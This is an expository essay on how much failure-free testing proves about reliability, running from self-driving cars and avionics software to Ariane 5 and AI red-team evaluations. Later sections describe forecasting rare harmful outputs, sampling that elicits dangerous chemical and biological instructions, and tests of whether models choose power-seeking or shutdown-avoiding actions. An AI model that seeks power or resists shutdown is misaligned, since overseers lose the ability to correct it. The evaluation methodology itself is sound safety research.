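In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few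 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

Even a car safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A car that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one that caused a tenth as many would have a 74 per cent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how long it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent if some deaths occurred. The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths, and 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 of them. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

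In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, one participant asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the idea that nobody could ever collect the evidence, but customers would already have most of the cars in a fleet that size, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what test driving could show before the cars went on sale. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the same exchange, defended their conclusion and stated one of its assumptions, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. An update to the driving software could break that assumption, and miles driven with the old version might then provide little evidence about the new one.

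The numbers are worse for software that flies aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A run without failures would have to last about three times as long to show the rate with 95 per cent confidence.

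Butler and Finelli looked at several ways around this, including running the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time.

Another approach is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as its developers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent over six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would reach the required reliability after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures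 also assume that the trend holds at failure rates far below any the experimenters observed.

Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, several moderately reliable programs can make a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli reply that nobody can test whether such rare failures are independent without running into the same problem.

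Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no preference among failure rates and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The chance that it runs for another t hours is therefore only 50 per cent. Similarly, an evaluator with a uniform prior who has seen B complete 200 trials without failing should give it about a 50 per cent chance of completing the next 200 without failing. Anyone who watches a system run for a thousand hours and is confident that it will run for a billion must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test.

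These arguments concern extremely low rates. Bounding a failure rate at one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten copies could complete in just over four months. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though it is unlikely to be practical in every case. He warns that where it is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

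### When one failure counts in a method's favour

An upper bound shows which failure rates a clean record makes implausible. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the record supports one rate over another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this ratio for tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security firm, and its mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check.

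Kaur takes a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection of harmful requests, and asks whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. Let p be 0.1 per cent. A clean result is then 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one:

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

One failure in 520 trials is 1.54 times as probable under the higher rate. The failure itself is twice as probable at twice the rate, and the other 519 trials multiply that ratio by 0.77. Neither result would change anyone's mind much.

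If the choice is instead between 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a single failure favours the *lower* rate by a factor of almost 7. In 520 trials, an evaluator would expect about 5.2 failures at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower one, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate but fits the lower rate much better. The table applies Kaur's formulas to the same number of trials and several pairs of rates.

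| Failure rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | favours the lower rate by 13.7 | favours the lower rate by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | favours the lower rate by 3.7 | favours the lower rate by 1.8 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | favours the lower rate by 1.7 | favours the higher rate by 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | favours the lower rate by 1.3 | favours the higher rate by 1.5 |
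| 0.01% and 0.005% | favours the lower rate by 1.03 | favours the higher rate by 1.95 |

Kaur defines the crossing rate as the value of p at which a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence. When p is small, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about e^(np/2), and one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of about 2e^(−np/2). These factors are equal when np = ln 2, so the crossing rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13 per cent for 520 trials. At twice the crossing rate, 0.27 per cent, one failure favours neither hypothesis.

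Kaur describes a clean result above the crossing rate as outweighing a single failure. This is easy to misunderstand, because above 0.27 per cent both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result does so more strongly. A clean result counts for safety more than one failure would count against it only at rates between 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

For 200 trials, the crossing rate is 0.35 per cent, almost 30 times A's recorded failure rate. B's clean record is therefore very weak evidence about whether B fails about as often as A or only half as often. A single failure would have been much stronger evidence. It would have favoured the higher rate by nearly a factor of 2, the most that one failure can do when one rate is twice the other.

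How much evidence a clean test must provide depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks the higher and lower failure rates equally likely for a model, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a clean result must then favour the lower rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 trials if the higher rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, even a clean test can't favour the lower rate by a factor of 2 when the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their tests for failures that rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

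### Trials that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent trials. The prompts in an AI test often come from a few templates. A model that handles one request safely will probably handle a close paraphrase safely too, so the second prompt adds less information than the first. The same problem arises when a program is tested 20 times on nearly the same input.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

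design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, it is about 153.

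Kaur warns against calculating exact bounds by putting the effective sample size into the rule of three, because the design effect describes how much the results vary and the effective sample size isn't a real count of trials. With an effective sample size of 274, this shortcut raises the upper bound from 0.57 to 1.1 per cent. Kaur recommends a model that represents the groups directly, such as the beta-binomial, which draws each group's failure rate from a beta distribution. For 52 groups of 10 with the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.82 per cent. The shortcut therefore overstates the effect of grouping in this case, though ignoring the groups is also wrong.

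The evaluator also has to know what counted as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 AI model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (two-sided). But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of those that were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but nobody can calculate it from the card.

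B's upper bound could be much higher if its trials were not independent. If its 200 trials were 10 situations repeated 20 times each, and B always behaves the same way in the same situation, the evaluator has only 10 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

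## When a few recorded failures support more trust than none

Suppose an evaluator knows that a method fails in either 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent of trials, and thinks the two rates equally likely. Testers run 1,000 trials. There is a 10 per cent chance that their apparatus can't register this method's failures at all. Otherwise, it registers every failure and gives no false alarms.

If the testers record no failures, the evaluator should be about 90 per cent confident that the method is the good one. If they record exactly one, the evaluator should be about 99.5 per cent confident. For a clean record, the calculation is:

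P(no failures | good) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.914

P(no failures | bad) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.100

The likelihood ratio is about 9. A bad method would fail about ten times in 1,000 trials, so it would almost never get a clean record from a working apparatus. Nearly all of the 0.100 is the chance that the apparatus is blind. For a single failure, the calculation is:

P(one failure | good) = 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.081

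P(one failure | bad) = 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0004

Here the likelihood ratio is about 207. A blind apparatus can't record a failure, so the recorded failure proves that the apparatus works. The other 999 trials are then strong evidence that the method is the good one.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that if a recorded failure would lower confidence, a clean record must raise it. Learning only that the record contains *at least* one failure would lower the evaluator's confidence to about 9 per cent, because a bad method is much more likely than a good one to have a recorded failure. Learning that it contains exactly one raises confidence, because a bad method would probably have had many more.

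The evaluator can check the apparatus without waiting for the method to fail by running a positive control, which is a known failure added to the test to see whether the apparatus detects it. If it does, and the 1,000 trials then show no failures, confidence that the method is good rises to about 99.995 per cent, higher than after either of the other results. Once the evaluator knows that the apparatus works, a failure lowers confidence in the method, as it ordinarily would.

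The control has to resemble the failures that matter. A moderate overdose might have shown that the Therac-25's sensors worked, but the massive overdose in Tyler overloaded them. Suppose that an apparatus that can't detect the real failures still has a 10 per cent chance of registering the control, because the control is easier to notice. If an apparatus registers the control and then records no failures, that gives about 98.8 per cent confidence, slightly less than a single real failure would give. A real failure also shows only that the apparatus can register failures of that kind, so a recorded blown fuse on a radiotherapy machine doesn't show that anyone would notice an overdose.

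The result also depends on the number of trials, as the table shows for the same method and apparatus.

| Trials | Confidence after no failures | After one failure | After no failures and a passed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 7% | 88% |
| 500 | 90% | 59% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 81% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

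With 200 trials, a bad method would fail only about twice, so one failure is a bad sign. At about 690 trials, one failure starts to support more trust than a clean record. A few failures therefore support more trust than none if the evaluator has real doubts about whether the tests could record a failure, nothing else has settled those doubts, and a bad method would have failed many more times.

The figures in the column for clean records without a control rise and then fall. Even the good method should fail about ten times in 100,000 trials, so a clean record of that length almost certainly means that the apparatus cannot detect failures. The evaluator has then learned nothing about the method, and the evaluator's confidence in it returns to 50 per cent.

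### Worst-case confidence when tests may be correlated

Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, who study software reliability, found a similar rise and fall without assuming that the apparatus may be unable to detect failures. They questioned whether tests are independent. Software can fail several times in a row because one failure corrupts its internal state, or because difficult inputs arrive together. A long run of successes may mean only that the inputs happened to be easy.

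In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao modelled this with two unknown numbers. The first, x, is the probability that the software fails in a test, and the second, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes come in clusters, which is positive correlation. If λ is smaller, they alternate more than chance would produce, which is negative correlation. The probability of n successes in a row is

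(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent, the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − x)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But if λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, and the probability is 1 − x however many tests there are. Software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing a million tests in a row.

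An evaluator rarely has enough evidence to justify a complete prior for x and λ. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the evaluator to state only a few beliefs. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives after the tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the approach to tests with failures. In their first example, the software is required to have a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the evaluator is 75 per cent confident that the probability is at most one in 100,000. The table applies their model to this example, with an invented 5 per cent chance of positive correlation and none of negative correlation. Each figure is the lowest confidence that the software meets the requirement. The last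 column also assumes that the failure probability is at least one in a million and that the one failure came somewhere in the middle of the tests.

| Tests | No failures, tests certainly independent | No failures, 5% doubt | One failure, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 7% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 49% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 96% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 1% | 56% |

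If the tests are certain to be independent, confidence rises towards 100 per cent as their number grows. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they are positively correlated, confidence peaks at about 36,000 tests and then falls towards zero. A much smaller chance only delays the fall. With a 0.1 per cent chance, confidence peaks at 99.7 per cent after about 77,000 tests but is down to about 3 per cent after a million.

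The fall happens because even software that fails once in 100,000 demands is unlikely to pass a million tests in a row if the tests are independent, but software that just misses the requirement is almost certain to pass them if the tests are perfectly correlated. Salako and Zhao suggest that unreliable software might keep passing in practice because the test inputs may be too easy, the test generator may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the output checker may miss errors. An evaluator relying on a long clean record needs other evidence to rule out these problems.

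A record with both successes and failures rules out the worst case, in which every test has the same result as the one before (λ = 1). If the correlation is weaker, software that just misses the requirement could still produce one isolated failure among 100,000 tests. But even at the λ that best fits this explanation, about 0.8, such software is less likely to produce that record than software that comfortably meets the requirement.

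Salako and Zhao write that after a few failures, confidence can eventually approach certainty as successes accumulate. In the example above, confidence rises at first but later falls. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a single failure is suspiciously few. After a million tests, the lowest confidence is back down to 56 per cent, and it tends to zero if the tests continue without another failure.

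Failures also don't help an evaluator whose initial confidence in the software was too low. If the failures are few and isolated, and the evaluator thought positive correlation was at least as likely as the software being very reliable, the lowest confidence is zero however many successes follow. When some failures came one after another, the same happens if the evaluator thought negative correlation was at least that likely. Salako and Zhao advise such evaluators to find stronger evidence before testing.

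The fall doesn't happen if the software might have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao's example is a protection system for a nuclear reactor, which may be simple enough to be perfect. Perfect software is certain to pass any number of tests, so the probability that the software is perfect doesn't fall as clean tests accumulate. If the evaluator starts out 75 per cent confident that the software has no faults and gives a 5 per cent probability to the test results being positively correlated, the lowest confidence that it meets the requirement rises to about 94 per cent and stays there. More clean tests can't raise it because they don't distinguish perfect software from perfectly correlated tests.

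Self-driving cars don't qualify for this exception. Salako and Zhao argue that the cars' software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it performs a complex task with imperfect machine learning. They analyzed how many miles a car must drive to show that it causes no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. Each additional failure greatly increased that number, and consecutive failures increased it further.

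These figures are worst cases over many priors, and an evaluator need not hold the prior that produces them. For clean records, the worst prior assigns the whole 5 per cent doubt to software that just misses the requirement and to perfect correlation. Someone might instead think correlation is equally likely for good and bad software. In the example, that person would still be 96 per cent confident after 100,000 clean tests and would return to the original 75 per cent after a million. The evaluator with the possibly blind apparatus returns to 50 per cent for the same reason. The worst-case confidence is useful when an evaluator must convince someone who shares only the stated beliefs.

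A later extension, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025), removes the doubt about the tests by assuming that they are independent. It calculates the lowest probability that software will handle its next demands without failing, and without that doubt, each recorded failure lowers this probability. With a uniform prior, the software must pass 4,602 tests without failing to have a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. If the evaluator states only how probable three ranges of the failure rate are under the same prior, as many as 46,861 tests may be needed in the worst case. One failure raises these totals to 9,229 and 52,320, and two raise them to 13,855 and 75,760.

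A failure also shows that the software is not perfect. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the lowest probability that the software will run without failure in future approaches 100 per cent as tests without a failure accumulate. Once the software has failed, that probability can never exceed 90.5 per cent, however many successes follow.

### Failure modes that have not appeared yet

Recorded failures can also help to estimate how many failures will come from modes that nobody has seen. Suppose that method A's 12 failures in 100,000 trials belong to nine failure modes. Seven modes appeared once, one appeared twice and one appeared three times. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of modes seen exactly once, f₁, and the number of trials, n:

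chance that the next trial fails in a new mode ≈ f₁ / n = 7 / 100,000 = 0.007 per cent

To see why this works, imagine removing one of A's trials at random and treating it as the next trial. It would show a new failure mode only if its mode appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 7 trials in 100,000. More formally, if mode i has probability pᵢ in each trial, the average value of f₁/n and the average probability of a new mode in the next trial are

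Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ and Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

These are almost equal when every mode is rare.

A's overall recorded failure rate is 0.012 per cent, so by this estimate more than half of its future failures would come from modes not yet in its record. Repairing all nine known modes would not prevent those failures. The estimate is rough, because a process that produces seven modes with a single failure each on average will often produce four or ten. It also depends on how finely failures are divided into modes. An engineer who sorted A's 12 failures into three broad types, with several failures in each, would estimate a zero chance of a new type.

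For B, the estimate is 0/200. Any method with no recorded failures would get an estimate of zero, whether the method is excellent or poor, so the estimate doesn't help the evaluator judge B.

According to *STADS* (2018), I. J. Good credited the estimate to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists later used such methods to estimate how many species they had not yet found. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied them to fuzzers, programs that test software with many generated inputs. In fuzzing, a "species" can be anything a tester can observe about how the software handles an input, such as which part of the code runs, and one input can belong to several species.

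This lets testers learn something from a clean record. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes one. A first error would be a new species, so it can't be more probable than the discovery of a new species of any kind. Suppose B is a program whose testers recorded which parts of the code each trial ran. If one part was run in only one of the 200 trials, and every other part in at least two, the estimated chance of a discovery in the next trial is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent.

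That is lower than the upper bound of 1.5 per cent from the rule of three, but it is only an estimate and may be too low by chance. Both numbers apply only to inputs like those in the tests, and users may supply inputs that the fuzzer would hardly ever generate.

Capture-recapture is another method from ecology. An ecologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later catches a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates what fraction of the population the first catch included. Two teams can search a method for failure modes in the same way. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ modes and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

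N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams examined A separately and each found six modes, with three in common. Together they found nine. The estimated total is 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, so about three remain unseen. The formula requires that every mode be equally easy to find and that one team's success not affect the other's. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy modes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If neither team finds anything, as with B, the formula gives 0/0, so there is no estimate.

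Fault seeding avoids that problem. Someone puts known faults into a copy of a program, and testers who don't know where those faults are look for faults of any kind. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80 per cent of the real ones too, so the program had about 15 real faults in total. Fault seeding measures how often testers find such faults, while a positive control shows whether a test can detect a certain failure at all.

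Planting faults to see how many the testers find also helps in judging a clean record. Suppose an evaluator thinks method B is equally likely to have one serious fault or none. If the testers find 95 of 100 planted faults and no real ones, the probability that B has the serious fault falls from 50 to about 5 per cent. This assumes that a real fault would be as easy to find as the planted ones, which is hard to verify because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

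### Estimating failures from near-failures

A test can be more informative if it measures how close the method came to failing. This is possible with language models because they usually generate text partly at random. A model may comply with a dangerous request only once in 10,000 attempts, so testers who look at a single response will almost certainly see a refusal.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened. Several of them worked at the AI company Anthropic. They call the probability that a query produces a certain unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. In a small set of test queries, every elicitation probability may be tiny. But a model in public use receives far more queries, and some will be more likely to produce the behaviour than any in the test.

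The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

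Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The method therefore forecasts that one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7 per cent. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have recorded no failures.

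To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

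These forecasts were mostly of the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent.

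They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medicine, and tested whether it would choose actions that increased its power or kept it from being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of the unwanted choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

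Jones and colleagues never made forecasts for more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking larger forecasts was too expensive. A company whose model answers billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries from the same source as the queries they made forecasts about. Real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

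Later work reduced the number of responses needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticised the earlier forecasts for relying on hand-made proxies such as particular sentences. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful response has a probability of one in 10,000 from the original model and one in two from the altered one, each appearance counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful response. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

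Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading a single response can be. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent. An innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

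The forecasts can also be consistently too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the straight-line method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example with a small model, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

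Their analysis separates several sources of error. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true scores curve away from the straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. If the test set lacks a rare kind of query that real users send, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100.

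Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that the straight line fitted their highest scores better, while discouraging changes that made the models riskier. They tested this in two artificial settings. The squared forecast error on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by about 14 in a grid with rare traps. The training used large sets of tasks that included the rare, dangerous kinds. If scores on common queries carry little information about the rare ones, no forecast based on common queries alone can be accurate.

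## Where the tests went and how hard they tried

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests reached. Severity is how likely a test was to expose a flaw if there was one. An engineer who drives a small car over every bridge in a county has covered all the bridges, but a bridge that would collapse under a lorry will probably survive the car. If she parks a line of loaded lorries on one bridge, she has tested that bridge severely but learned little about the others.

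Coverage limits severity, because a test can't expose a flaw it never reaches. If the testers are certain to notice a failure,

chance of exposing a flaw = chance of reaching it × chance of triggering it once there

A broad but gentle test might have a 90 per cent chance of reaching a flaw and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of triggering it. That test will expose the flaw 4.5 per cent of the time. A narrow but harsh test, with chances of 20 and 80 per cent, will expose it 16 per cent of the time. Both tests will usually produce a clean record even though the flaw is there.

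### Tests that differ from real use

An operational profile lists the situations in which a method is used and how often each occurs. John Musa, who studied software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories, recommended in 1993 that testers write down this profile and choose their tests in the same proportions. If one call in 50 through a telephone exchange is a conference call, one test in 50 should be of a conference call. The failure rate in the tests is then an estimate of the failure rate in use.

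If situations occur in different proportions in testing and in real use, a clean result may imply nothing about how often the method fails in use. Kaur gives the example of a method that always fails in situations of kind A and never fails in any other. If A makes up one test in 100,000 but 99 per cent of real use, a run of 520 tests has about a 99.5 per cent chance of being clean, yet the method fails its users 99 per cent of the time.

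To get from the tests to real use, the evaluator needs a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the two are related. A simple one is that no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests. Let P(x) be how common situation x is in use, Q(x) how common it is in the tests, and h(x) the chance that the method fails in it. Then

failure rate in use = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ k × Σ Q(x)h(x) = k × failure rate in tests

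With k = 5, the upper bound from B's 200 clean trials rises from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. An evaluator who knows more about the trials may be able to calculate a more exact bound. Suppose B is a system that detects pedestrians, 190 of its trials took place by day and 10 by night, and half its use is at night. The ten clean night trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent at night, so the upper bound for overall use is about 13 per cent. If B had no night trials, no value of k would work, and B could fail every time it was used in the dark.

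The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, met such a situation on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, had practically the same design and software as Ariane 4's, which had never failed in this way. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains what was different.

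Before launch, part of the software aligns the system by working out which way is down and which way is north. Its results are meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

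During those seconds, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high in the time available. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number passed the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

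Further Ariane 4 flights would never have revealed this fault. The linking assumption was that what worked on Ariane 4 would work on Ariane 5, and it was false for this one number.

The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The engineers tested the unit rigorously under environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to replace the real units with software models in simulations of whole flights, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Board also criticised the project's view that software should count as correct until shown to be at fault, and preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct.

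### Running the code is not the same as testing it

Programmers often measure coverage by the share of a program's code that the tests run. The Ariane 4 flights had covered the faulty line by that measure, since the software ran it on every flight with that system, but none of those flights had produced the numbers that made it fail.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well code coverage indicates whether tests will find faults. They drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. A tool made thousands of altered copies of each program, each with one small fault, such as a reversed condition. The researchers counted how many of these copies each set detected.

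They calculated each test set's fault detection rate in two ways. The share of all faults detected depends partly on how much of the program the set ran. The share of faults detected in the code it ran shows how thoroughly it tested that code.

The researchers measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if coverage and effectiveness rank the sets in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For the share of all faults, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. For thoroughness, it was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four of the programs, but −0.35 in HSQLDB, a database system, where sets that ran more of the code tended to detect a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran.

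Much of this relationship came from the number of tests, since a larger set usually runs more code and finds more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, τ always fell. For Joda Time, a program that handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, τ for the share of all faults fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one similar to what US regulators require for the most critical aircraft software, made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may reveal inadequate tests but that high coverage doesn't show that tests are effective.

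Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this approach with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020). They point out that coverage and the number of tests are so closely linked that fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. A weak correlation among sets of equal size therefore doesn't show that coverage is unimportant. Developers also don't choose a fixed number of tests at random. An earlier study by Gopinath compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between coverage and the detection of artificial faults.

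The critique makes it harder to say how much coverage helps tests find faults, but high coverage still doesn't guarantee that they will. Chen and colleagues also analysed 231 real faults, each with a large pool of tests. For about 30 per cent of the faults, only one test in the pool exposed the fault. A random half of such a pool would have had only a 50 per cent chance of including that test.

Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any alteration the developers' full set of tests missed was not really a fault. In one program they set aside 35 per cent of the alterations for this reason. Some of these probably did no harm, but the study's measure of effectiveness leaves out any real faults among them.

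### Test prompts and ordinary queries

Nobody can list every request that people might make of an AI model, but researchers can compare the requests in a safety test with those users make. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. Prompts within the safety tests had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the users' queries. Two standard measures, one based on words and the other on meaning, gave nearly the same result.

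The two safety tests also differed from each other about as much as they did from the users' queries. A model that passes both has therefore not been tested on two independent samples of real use.

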